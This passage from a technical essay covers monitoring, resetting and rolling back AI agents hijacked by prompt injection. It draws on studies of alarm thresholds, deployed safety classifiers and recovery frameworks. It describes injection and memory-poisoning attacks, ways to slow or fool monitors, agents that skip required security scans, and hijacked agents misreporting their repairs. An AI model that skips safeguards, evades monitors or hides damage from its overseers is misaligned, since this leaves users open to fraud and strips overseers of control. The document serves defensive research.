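Something similar happens with requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for approval before certain actions. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% have bypassed permissions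 or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

OpenAI warns that people will bypass a defense that is slow or noisy. For its AI code reviewer, it accepted slightly more missed problems to get higher precision, because precision matters more for whether people keep using the tool.

### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can raise fewer false alarms without ignoring weak evidence by adding up that evidence over several steps. The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) applies it to prompt injections that unfold slowly.

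After each step, the test compares how likely the observation would be if the agent were hijacked with how likely it would be otherwise. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the evidence, ℓ, which the test adds to a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

The detector raises an alarm when its running total reaches a threshold h. If a monitor flags 30% of a hijacked agent's steps and 5% of ordinary ones, each flag adds ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, and each step without a flag subtracts 0.31. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long record of harmless work doesn't offset the flags from a later attack.

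*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives two results that explain the trade-off between false alarms and delay. The mean number of steps between false alarms, A, is at least e^h, so the company can set h to ln(A). After a hijacking, the total rises by an average of D per step, where D is the mean evidence from a hijacked step. The average delay is therefore roughly:

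ln(A) / D

With A = 10,000 and D = 1, the delay is about nine steps. If each step takes a few seconds, the delay is under a minute, well within the ten-minute hold on the assistant's emails. The monitor in the example provides weaker evidence, with a D of 0.32, so it would take about 28 steps.

Making false alarms much rarer adds only a little delay. With D = 1, increasing A from 10,000 to a million adds fewer than five steps. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when A is large, no test can do substantially better than this formula in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that work.

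A is measured in steps, so the company has to convert it to a false-alarm rate per task. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes the same point about false alarms per word-piece and per document. If A is 10,000 and tasks last 30 steps, about one harmless task in 330 has a false alarm.

An attacker can lengthen the delay by making each step look more ordinary, since halving D doubles the number of steps before the alarm. The formula also assumes that the steps provide independent evidence, but an agent's steps are usually related. The test also needs time to accumulate evidence. Catching an attack within three steps at A = 10,000 would require a D of about three. An attack that needs only one outward action leaves almost nothing to add up, so the company has to hold or forbid that action.

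### Graded responses

Security teams faced the same dilemma before AI agents existed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A company can avoid both extremes by matching the response to the strength of the evidence.

The mildest response is another check. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which a user gradually tries to get around a model's safety training, and runs a further analysis when the total nears the alarm threshold. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM for routine monitoring of agents and a language model as a judge only when needed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a system that sends cases scoring between two thresholds to a more expensive model.

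These checks can take a lot of computing if the first threshold is too low. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many checks their probes would trigger, assuming that 1% of tool outputs contain attacks. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each. A stricter threshold reduced the number of checks to about 20,000, but the probe then missed about a fifth of successful attacks. Their probe with matched training data required about 21,000 checks and missed far fewer successful attacks. They project that it would require about 73,000 checks if half of normal outputs contained harmless instructions to people.

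If the evidence is stronger, the program can freeze the outbox while it investigates. In read-only mode, the assistant can keep reading invoices and drafting ledger entries, but the program refuses payments, emails, web fetches and changes to the real ledger. A reset comes next. In the most serious cases, the program can stop the task and call the bookkeeper.

The table uses the decision rule to show when each response is better than doing nothing. The costs are invented, and each response is assumed to prevent the full $2,000 loss.

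| Response | Cost if unneeded | Worthwhile if the chance of hijacking exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the outbox for a minute | $0.05 | 0.0025% |
| Switch to read-only mode | $0.50 | 0.025% |
| Reset the assistant | $4 | 0.2% |
| Stop the task and call the bookkeeper | $40 | 2% |

The first two responses only postpone the loss. The company has to use the time to find out whether the assistant is hijacked.

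### False alarms in deployed systems

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives unusually detailed figures for a monitor in real use. Auto mode automatically allows file reads and edits within the user's project, and a classifier reviews riskier actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not web pages or other tool results, so text in those results cannot influence it directly. Its fast first stage is instructed to lean toward blocking, and a second stage reasons in more detail about any action the first stage flags.

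| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Risky actions by overeager agents missed | Attempts to steal data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second from 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, and the third from 1,000 synthetic tests. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. It keeps 89% of the true alarms about overeager agents and 96% of those about data theft. It therefore performs much like the second check in the earlier example.

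If errors were independent, the first stage alone would wrongly block at least one action in 93% of sessions with 30 harmless actions, and the two stages together would do so in 11%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct.

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the program asks the user to take over, or stops the agent if no user is available. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would need about 5,000 actions to reach 20 blocks. Three false alarms in a row are more likely than if errors were independent, because the agent may retry something that the classifier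 keeps misjudging.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

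The reviewer refused 0.9% of actions in a separate sample that users had approved. This rate may overstate its errors, since users often approve things they shouldn't. The rate also covers only actions that leave the sandbox. In the example above, refusals made up about 1% of reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. A company comparing monitors therefore needs to know which actions each rate covers.

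The reviewer caught 99.3% of OpenAI's synthetic injection attacks, but in an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, it lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol only from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

The lowest published rate comes from a system that detects a different kind of attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that stop people from using jailbreaks to get information about dangerous weapons. In a trial on Anthropic's production traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of cases, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It first runs a probe that uses little compute, then runs a more compute-intensive combination of classifiers on whatever the probe flags. Requests about such weapons are easier to separate from ordinary traffic than forged invoices are from real ones, so a monitor for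 the accounts assistant may not reach that rate.

The same detector can also have very different false-positive rates on different material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier version, reports a rate of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set. Munirathinam found that adding a detector raised false positives from 0.9% to 3.8% on harmless text containing words common in attacks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a small stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions.

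The company should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own invoices. If a monitor raises no alarms on n harmless outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless outputs with no alarms.

### Attackers who provoke alarms

If suspicious text alone triggers a reset, an attacker can stop the assistant without hijacking it. At $4 each, a thousand suspicious emails would cost the company $4,000, and a steady stream could keep the assistant from finishing its work. The emails don't have to contain a working attack, because some probes also flag harmless notices formatted like attacks.

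Some website owners already try to disrupt AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for injections and found that site operators had placed about 80% of them. One common template told the model to return random numbers, and another told it to stop with an error. In the researchers' tests, models obeyed these instructions at most 8% of the time. But if a monitor resets the agent whenever it finds one, the site disrupts the agent even when the model would have ignored the instruction.

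Quarantining the suspicious document and resetting the assistant only when its behavior also looks wrong would make this much harder. Auto mode has some of this protection. Its probe responds to suspicious text by adding a warning to the agent's context, and only the agent's own actions count toward the limits of three and 20 blocks.

Munirathinam's detector becomes stricter toward a source after repeated near-misses, which helps against someone testing the filter. But if an attacker can send emails that appear to come from a real supplier, a few near-misses could cause the detector to block that supplier's genuine invoices. The company should apply this rule only to senders whose identity it has verified.

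Frequent false alarms can also make it easier for a real attack to succeed. Axelsson cites old advice that a burglar should try to get past an alarm system during business hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could likewise send harmless but suspicious emails for a week, wait for the bookkeeper to start dismissing the alerts or raise the threshold, and then send the fraudulent invoice. Grouping repeated alerts about the same sender or wording would reduce interruptions without making the monitor less sensitive.

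## Resetting the agent: what to restore, remove and replace

Restoring a checkpoint is only part of resetting a hijacked agent. The fraudulent invoice is still in the mailbox, any password the attacker copied still works, and a note the accounts assistant saved for later tasks may reintroduce the false account number. Researchers have paid this stage little attention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 247 aim to keep attacks out, 14 repair compromised state, and two support incident response.

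### The order of the steps, and who takes them

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* sets out a response to a much larger emergency, in which hidden instructions activate in many agents at once. Its order also works for one assistant. The defender removes the agent's ability to act, preserves the evidence, rebuilds each kind of stored state from a trusted source and returns the agent's powers gradually. With a rollback added, the procedure looks like this:

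| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stop tool calls, the outbox, scheduled jobs and messages to other agents | The program that runs the agent |
| Revoke | Cancel the agent's keys, passwords and login sessions | A login service outside the sandbox |
| Preserve | Copy the logs and the contaminated state to separate storage | The host machine |
| Locate | Find where the hostile text entered and what the agent did afterward | A separate model, with a person checking if the stakes are high |
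| Roll back | Restore a checkpoint from before that point | The program that runs the agent |
| Remove | Quarantine the source and everything derived from it | The program, with a security engineer for memories and settings |
| Compensate | Request refunds, send corrections, replace leaked passwords | A person with authority over the accounts |
| Restart or end | Start a clean agent with new credentials, or hand the task to a person | The program or the user |

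Freezing comes first because it is almost instant and does little harm if the alarm is false. It doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the assistant's mailbox key and can use it from another computer, so the company also has to cancel the key. The company needs to secure the logs before the rollback, which could otherwise erase the record of what the attacker changed. It needs that record to find the source, remove what came from it and compensate for any released actions.

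Locating the source is the least certain step. Even DART correctly identified an injected segment only about four times in five on most of the models tested. If two documents look suspicious, the company should return the agent to the checkpoint before it read the earlier document, even though that discards more work.

The hijacked agent should not do any of these jobs. Its context still contains the attacker's instructions, so it may leave changes off the list or declare a contaminated file clean. Cleanup also requires powerful tools, such as those for deleting files and writing to suppliers. An attacker could prepare for the cleanup by adding an instruction to the invoice for the assistant to restore the ledger from the attached copy if anyone reports an error.

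### What survives clearing the conversation

Clearing the conversation removes the injected paragraph from the agent's context, but it doesn't undo changes the agent may already have made because of it. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it added a command to Claude Code's settings that ran at the start of every session, and a similar one to a code editor's settings. The commands stole credentials again and looked for other projects to copy themselves into. This was ordinary malware, but a hijacked agent that can edit its own settings could add the same kind of command.

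Injected content can also remain in stored memories. The same paper describes a study in which documents and web pages led assistants to save false memories about their users. One model saved them up to 99.8% of the time. When a later session retrieved such a memory, the assistant took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests. Agents can also create memories without being explicitly asked, by summarizing a long conversation or turning a finished task into a reusable procedure. Summaries are especially risky because they can keep the attacker's instruction but omit its source, such as an invoice.

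An attack on an agent's memory or document store can stay hidden for weeks. Of the 34 such attacks in Truong-Le and colleagues' collection, 31 take effect only when the agent later retrieves the poisoned entry. A restarted agent that behaves well for a day may not have retrieved that entry yet.

The defender therefore has to rebuild each kind of state separately. (A skill, in the table, is a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for certain tasks.)

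| State | How the injection survives there | How to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | They repeat the instruction without its source | Write new ones from messages that predate the injection |
| Working files | They contain the attacker's edits, or text the agent will read again | Restore them from the checkpoint |
| Stored memories | They return in a later task as a false fact or approval | Rebuild them from records that show where each entry came from |
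| Skills and tool descriptions | They load the instruction whenever the agent uses them | Reinstall the approved versions |
| Startup commands and scheduled jobs | They run without any conversation | List them all and delete any that nobody approved |
| Other agents | They store the message and may send it back | Clean each one before reconnecting it |

Restoring an old copy of the whole memory database is quicker, but the copy may contain the poisoned entry. If the company has no record of where memories came from, it may have to delete everything the assistant saved since the earliest suspicious date.

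The company should revoke the agent's old credentials at once but issue new ones only after it has rebuilt everything else, because a leftover startup command could steal the new credentials too.

### When the same page hijacks the agent again

If the fraudulent invoice is still in the mailbox after a rollback, the assistant will open it again next, which gives the attacker another try.

Let q be the chance that the invoice hijacks the assistant on one reading, and m the chance that the monitor misses the hijacking. If the program restarts the assistant after every alarm, the cycle ends only when the assistant resists the invoice or the monitor misses the attack. The chance that it ends with a missed attack is:

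qm / (1 − q(1 − m))

If q is 90% and m is 10%, a single reading leads to a missed attack 9% of the time, but repeated restarts raise this to 47%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the monitor instead catches the same text every time, the assistant may keep restarting and never finish.

The safest fix is to move the invoice to a quarantine folder that the assistant cannot read and let a person handle it. The attacker can send the same text again, so the program should also check new messages for it. Alternatively, the program can remove the attacker's instructions and keep the rest of the invoice, or warn the restarted assistant about them. A warning should not quote the attacker's words, because quoting them made DART's reminders backfire on some small models.

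### AIR: repairs by rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies security teams' incident-response routine to AI agents. Developers write rules that each have a trigger, a check and a remedy. One rule, triggered by the agent's Python tool, checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others.

After each tool call, the agent inspects its environment and evaluates the rules for that tool. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and ends the task. It then writes a guardrail, a new rule that blocks similar plans in future tasks.

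Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on programming, simulated household and web-browsing tasks. To measure recurrence, they ran a sample of tasks three times, keeping the guardrails from earlier rounds.

| Agent | Incidents detected | Incidents repaired | Incidents in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 542 of 567 | All 122 that AIR could attempt to repair | 54, 6, 0 (100 tasks) |
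| Household | 143 of 143 | 134 of 143 | 67, 5, 2 (100 tasks) |
| Browsing | 44 of 47 | 43 of 44 detected | 8, 1, 0 (50 tasks) |

AIR raised no false alarms in 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browsing tasks, although the browsing agent completed only eight of its 35. The checks made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

The repair figures leave out most of the programming incidents because Xiao and colleagues treated 18 of the 25 categories, covering 445 incidents, as irreversible. One of these categories was deleting sensitive files, which a defender with a checkpoint could have reversed. AIR has no checkpoints and repairs damage only through new actions.

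The recurrence results are encouraging because they show that the guardrails stop a familiar incident from happening again. But each round used the same tasks, so the results don't show whether the guardrails would stop a new attack. The false-alarm test counted harmless tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, but it didn't measure how often the new guardrails would block harmless plans.

AIR's main weakness against prompt injection is that the agent checks and repairs its own work. A hijacked agent might report that nothing is wrong. Many of the tests did not cover this case, because they gave the agent a risky request directly, with no attacker's instruction to hide the result. A hijacked agent could also write a harmful guardrail, such as one that blocks payments to an honest supplier, which would affect every later task. A separate program should run the checks, and a person should approve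 new guardrails.

The written remedies are still worth keeping. When the agent had to improvise without them, its repair rate fell by 21 percentage points in browsing tasks and 11 in household tasks. These agents had no reason to sabotage the repair, so even a trustworthy agent needs a plan prepared in advance.

### SafeHarness: rollback and fewer tools

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does the diagnosis outside the agent. It uses fixed rules to give each proposed tool call a risk score. The system allows low-risk calls, blocks high-risk ones, and sends the rest to a separate model, which judges them safe, unsafe or uncertain. In uncertain cases, the model also judges whether the user's intent or an injection caused the call.

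If SafeHarness detects an injection, it blocks the call and restores the newest checkpoint, which includes the files and stored memory. It also removes one level of tool access, starting with destructive tools and then network access. After five safe actions in a row, it restores one level.

This design has several gaps for a defender who wants a clean restart. SafeHarness saves a checkpoint every three steps and always restores the newest one, so an injection that arrived four steps ago may be in the restored state. The published algorithm also doesn't remove the attacker's text from the conversation after a rollback. Calls that the rules or the model immediately flag as unsafe don't trigger a rollback, so earlier damage can remain even after the agent attempts a plainly dangerous command. And if the agent loses access to tools, an attacker can get that access back by telling the agent to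 do five harmless things first.

The test results are hard to interpret. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in a simple agent loop, attacks hidden in tool outputs succeeded 43.5% of the time without protection and 25.5% with SafeHarness. But even without an attack, the unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of the runs that reached a decision, since many of the benchmark's requests were themselves dangerous. The reported attack success rates equal the share of attacked tasks with any unsafe behavior, so they seem to include harm that the attacks didn't cause. The results also combine the effects of filtering, permissions and rollback, so we can't tell from them how much rollback contributed.

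SafeHarness did worst against forged conversation history. In an agent that stores skills for itself, these attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time without SafeHarness and 54.0% with it. The attacks placed the forged messages at the start of the task, before the first checkpoint, so a rollback had no clean conversation to return to.

### AgentSentry: cleaning the context and continuing

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that doesn't require a rollback. (It is unrelated to Agent-Sentry, which traces the source of each argument.) Each time a tool returns outside text, AgentSentry reruns the model without carrying out the actions it proposes. In one rerun, it replaces the user's request with a question about whether the text contains attempts to control the agent, and asks for the exact passages. In another, it keeps the user's request but deletes those passages.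 If the agent no longer proposes the action it had planned, the deleted instructions probably caused it.

AgentSentry then leaves the passages out of the context and has the agent propose a new action. Before allowing an outward action, it checks that the user's request or the remaining text supports sensitive details such as the recipient. It also compares several consecutive steps to catch influence that builds up slowly.

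With AgentSentry, none of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three older models that Zhang and colleagues tested. AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. On 560 attacked office tasks, the agent completed 92.3% when AgentSentry cleaned the context and continued, but only 55.4% when it ended the task at the alarm. Neither version let an attack succeed, so continuing let the agent complete 207 more tasks without weakening security in this test. However, harmless tasks took 38 seconds on average with AgentSentry, instead of 17.

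Longer attacks were harder to stop. In 96 tests with delayed instructions, poisoned memories or attacks spread over several documents, 11 succeeded. AgentSentry also lists attacker-controlled state outside the cleaned text as a limitation, so the method would not correct a ledger entry that the assistant had already changed.

In a separate test, two of 19 attacks designed to evade AgentSentry succeeded. Both presented a false recipient as a fact rather than an instruction. A forged notice of new bank details works the same way, so deleting every instruction from the invoice would still leave the attacker's account number.

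### Walking back through what the agent wrote

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, August 2026) describes a framework that uses a small separate model to investigate drift, meaning any departure from the user's task, including one caused by an injection. An outside detector supplies the step where the drift probably began, and the model works backward from there.

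At each step, the model judges whether the agent was still doing the user's task. If not, it lists what the agent wrote or changed and uses the affected applications' documentation to sort those changes into reversible and irreversible. The model stops only after finding several good steps in a row, because a hijacked agent may briefly do something useful. The framework rolls the conversation back if the agent only read things, but sends a report to a person if the agent changed anything, even reversibly.

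A company using this method should start from the agent's latest step. The published algorithm starts from the suspected beginning of the attack, which could miss changes the agent made afterward.

El Hamraoui and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model for this job and tested it on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. All the attacks caused the agent only to read, and without recovery its task score fell to zero.

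| Attack and agent | Score without an attack | Score after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Source gone after rollback, GPT-4o | 35.3% | 27.5% |
| Source still present, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Source still present, GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 7.5% |

When the source was still present, the framework warned the restarted agent about it. GPT-4o usually used the warning, but GPT-4o-mini often didn't, which is a good reason to block the source instead of relying on the agent to ignore it.

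The researchers say the recovery model must resist the text that hijacked the agent, but they did not test it against attacks aimed at it. Its fixed output format helps a little, since it can only request a rollback or call a person, but an attacker who makes a bad step look normal could still end the search too early. The model also improved least at judging whether an action can be undone, and it may output an undo command that doesn't exist. A company that has already sorted its tools by reversibility can use that list instead of the model's judgment.

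### Continuing or ending the task

The four designs make different choices about the user's unfinished work.

| Design | Who diagnoses the problem | What it restores or removes | What happens to the task | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | The agent | Damage it can repair with new actions | Ends | None of the unfinished task |
| SafeHarness | Rules and a separate model | Files and memory | Continues with fewer tools | 67.5% of attacked tasks completed safely, against 45.6% unprotected |
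| AgentSentry | Reruns of the agent's model | Instructions in outside text | Continues | 92.3% of attacked tasks, against 55.4% if it ends them |
| Drift recovery | A separate small model | The conversation | Restarts, or goes to a person | Task score of 27.5%, against 35.3% without an attack |

The percentages come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. (The SafeHarness row is for the simple agent loop, averaged over five kinds of attack.)

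Continuing the session is reasonable if the alarm comes before the agent has acted on the injection and the program can identify the text responsible. AgentSentry often meets these conditions because it checks before each action. Once the agent has changed files, saved memories or contacted anyone, cleaning its context doesn't undo those effects, so the company should end the session and start a new agent from a clean checkpoint.

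Ending a session wastes little work if each invoice is a separate task, like the separate transactions in the outbox. Stopping at the seventh of 30 invoices then leaves only that invoice unprocessed, instead of all 24 that remain.

### A full reset of the accounts assistant

Suppose the assistant edits the real ledger directly and has finished six invoices. At 10:01 the program saves a checkpoint and the assistant opens the seventh invoice, which is fraudulent. By 10:04 it has changed the supplier's account number in the ledger, queued a payment for 6 p.m. and saved the new number as a memory. It has also sent the number to the purchasing department's agent through an internal chat, which has no outbox. It then processes the eighth invoice correctly. At 10:14 it tries to email out the supplier list, and the rule against sending that list blocks the email and raises an alarm.

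| Time | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14 | Surrounding program | Freezes the assistant's tools, outbox and payment queue, and pauses the purchasing agent |
| 10:14 | Login service | Cancels the assistant's keys |
| 10:15 | Host machine | Copies the logs, ledger and memories to separate storage |
| 10:17 | Separate model and security engineer | Trace the account number to the seventh invoice and list every action that used it |
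| 10:25 | Surrounding program | Restores the context, ledger and memories from 10:01, and deletes the queued payments and the blocked email |
| 10:30 | Security engineer | Quarantines the invoice, checks for new scheduled jobs and removes the number from the purchasing agent's memory |
| 10:40 | Bookkeeper | Calls the supplier on the number on file and corrects an order form that the purchasing agent had sent out |
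| 10:50 | Surrounding program | Starts a new assistant with new keys at the eighth invoice |

The first six invoices need no rework. The seventh stays with the bookkeeper, who learns from the call that the supplier never changed banks. The new assistant processes the eighth again, even though the old one got it right, because nobody can be sure the injection didn't affect it. If a colleague has edited the ledger since 10:01, the program has to merge that edit into the restored copy.

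At first, the new assistant can only read invoices and draft entries. The engineer gives it a test invoice containing a harmless injection, then restores its access to email and finally to payments.

This reset takes more than half an hour and involves two people, so it costs far more than the $4 in the earlier threshold calculation. The company can keep most resets cheap by automating everything up to the rollback and calling people only when the log shows an action that the checkpoint cannot reverse. The message to the purchasing agent was such an action. An outbox for internal messages would have held it until the ten-minute delay ended at 10:14, which was barely long enough.

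## How a rollback can create new security failures

Suppose the bookkeeper confirms a supplier's new account by phone and approves a $2,000 payment at 4:30 p.m. The surrounding program saves a checkpoint at 4:35, the accounts assistant queues the payment at 4:40, and the bank receives it at 6:00. At 6:10 a monitor detects that a later email has hijacked the assistant, and the program restores the 4:35 checkpoint. The restored assistant has the $2,000 approval but no record of using it, so it queues the payment again. The company pays the supplier twice even though the checkpoint was clean and the program restored it correctly.

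### States that never existed together

The double payment illustrates the main finding of *Safe to Resume?*, the August 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues compared how 12 systems save agents' state. A program can restore every saved value correctly and still leave the agent in a combination of states that never existed. If the checkpoint dates from time c and the rollback happens at time r, the agent resumes from:

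(K at time c, ρ, W at time r)

K is everything inside the recovery boundary. ρ is the rest of the agent's own state, which may be newer than the checkpoint, or older if some component restarted from scratch. W is the outside world, including the bank and the mailbox, which a rollback does not change.

Execution continuity requires that the states, decisions, assumptions and effects relevant to security fit together after a recovery as they would in some valid run without a rollback. A rollback can violate this requirement by producing a state that no uninterrupted run could reach, such as a passing scan result next to a file that nobody scanned. It can also permit a next step that no uninterrupted run would permit, such as using one approval twice.

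Wu and colleagues describe five ways this happens.

A checkpoint may leave out state that the agent depends on. Suppose an agent checks a configuration file and notes that it passed, but the checkpoint saves only the note. After a crash, the system rebuilds the file from an old template, and the agent relies on the note and installs a configuration that nobody checked.

A rollback can restore an agent's conversation and files to different moments. For example, an agent might repair a vulnerable file, test it and record that the tests passed. If a rollback then returns the conversation to just after the tests but the file to just before the repair, the agent may submit the vulnerable version without testing it again. This can happen in Cline, which can restore files and task history separately.

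The outside world may have changed since the checkpoint. Suppose an agent saves a list of employees who should receive confidential documents, and one of them then leaves the company. A rollback restores the old list, and the agent sends the next document to a former employee.

When an agent repeats work after a rollback, the result can be different. Suppose an agent runs a random sample of the available tests before releasing software. One test finds a defect, but the agent crashes before recording the result. On the second attempt, the sample omits that test, and the agent releases the defective software. An attacker who can trigger repeated rollbacks gets a new chance each time to get the defect past the tests.

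A rollback can also erase the record of an action without undoing its effect. For example, an agent might ask a cloud service for a new access key and crash before recording it. After the rollback, the agent asks again and gets a second key. The first key still works, but nobody knows to cancel it. The double payment to the supplier is the same kind of failure.

The researchers turned three of these failures into working attacks in which the attacker never altered a checkpoint. In Hermes, an agent released malicious code as verified because the scan result was for a cleaned version of the files. In Cline, a mail-forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox ended up on a real one. In LangGraph, one approval led to two payments.

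### How often the failures occur

To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 executions. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, a benchmark of command-line, database and simulated household tasks. In each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own mechanism and repeated the later steps where necessary. The table groups the results by recovery boundary: framework state (LangGraph and CrewAI), workspace (Hermes and Cline) and virtual machine (E2B).

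| Failure | Framework state (694 runs) | Workspace (694 runs) | Virtual machine (347 runs) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 90.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent saved state | 0% | 70.5% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 14.3% | 6.3% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Different outcome on replay | 72.6% | 71.3% | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| Forgotten external effect | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

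Saving the whole virtual machine eliminated the first two failures, since the files and running programs all came from the same moment, but it didn't undo changes outside the machine. Saving files and some of the conversation created a problem that framework checkpoints didn't have, because the restored files and conversation could no longer match.

These rates cover many ordinary mistakes, not just exploitable vulnerabilities, because the researchers counted a mismatch as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of the task. But they also sampled 30 of the failures and built an attack on each, assuming that the attacker had supplied one of the agent's skills, and all 30 attacks worked.

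The 2.3% figure for forgotten effects is probably far too low for an agent like the accounts assistant. Most of the benchmark tasks stay inside a sandbox or a local database, while the assistant pays people and sends email all day.

Some of the mismatches came from vague wording. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the saved states whose meaning depended on the situation, including 222 uses of "now". If the assistant's saved plan is to pay everything due "today", a rollback the next morning changes which invoices the plan covers. Writing the date into the plan avoids this.

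A restored agent can lose track of its outside actions whether the system saves before or after them. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows, each with one outside action such as a payment or a message, and interrupted them between the action and the save. When the agent acted before saving, recovery failed in 90 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved before acting, recovery failed in 93, typically because it skipped an action that had never happened. The system needs a record that connects the agent's progress with what the outside service did.

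### Skipping a safeguard during recovery

A restarted agent still has to finish its task, but some of its tools may be unavailable because the reset cancelled keys and paused services. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when the tool that fails is a safeguard. In one example, an agent must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. When the scanner goes down, the agent finishes the job by uploading the report unscanned. The researchers call this a workflow security downgrade. An attacker can cause one by making the scanner fail, without giving the agent any instructions.

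The study covered seven models and 12 kinds of task involving files, uploads and database queries. When the researchers made the safeguard fail, agents dropped a required protection afterward in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When the faults were random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%). Part of the gap is due to differences in how often agents encountered the fault. In 39 of the 50 runs where agents dropped a protection, they still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed that the protection was missing.

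Agents also skipped safeguards when nothing had failed, in 84 of 251 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a targeted fault it had worked without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its such runs. Most of the seven models are well behind the current frontier, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

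Giving agents better information did not reliably prevent unprotected actions. In 68 runs of a second experiment, agents took such actions even after a tool gave them verified evidence that the check had failed.

### ARGUS: attaching the safeguard to the action

ARGUS, the remedy Ma and colleagues propose, attaches each requirement to the action it protects, however the agent reaches that action. The company's own rules might require a clean scan and a valid authorization for any upload. The agent cannot remove that rule, even if it switches tools or rewrites its plan.

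ARGUS keeps evidence that each requirement has been met and ties that evidence to a specific file version and destination. If a file changes after it is scanned, the scan no longer counts. When the agent proposes a new plan, ARGUS tries it on copies. For instance, it would reject a plan that edits a file before backing it up, because the backup would not contain the original. ARGUS rechecks the requirements against the current state just before each real action.

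The researchers tested ARGUS in 864 runs with four models. Of the 288 runs without enforcement, 97 lost a required protection. None of the 576 runs with enforcement did. The researchers say a correctly built gate should produce this result, so it shows that the gate worked in their setup. It is little evidence of how well the gate would work in a real company, where some tool might bypass it.

In half of the 576 runs, ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, while in the other half it also gave the agent guidance on what was missing and how to obtain it. When the safeguard failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve, and Qwen Plus gained less. The agents carried out only 21 approved recovery plans in the whole experiment, so most of the benefit came from the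 guidance.

In a separate test, researchers scripted 112 attempts, including payments, to act on permission that had expired or changed between the plan and the action. A version of ARGUS that relied on previously recorded permission rejected none of them. A version that rechecked permission just before acting rejected all 112 and still allowed the legitimate recoveries. In the payment tests, raising a fee from 20 to 21 required a new approval, even though the higher fee was within the permitted limit.

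### Approvals that work only once

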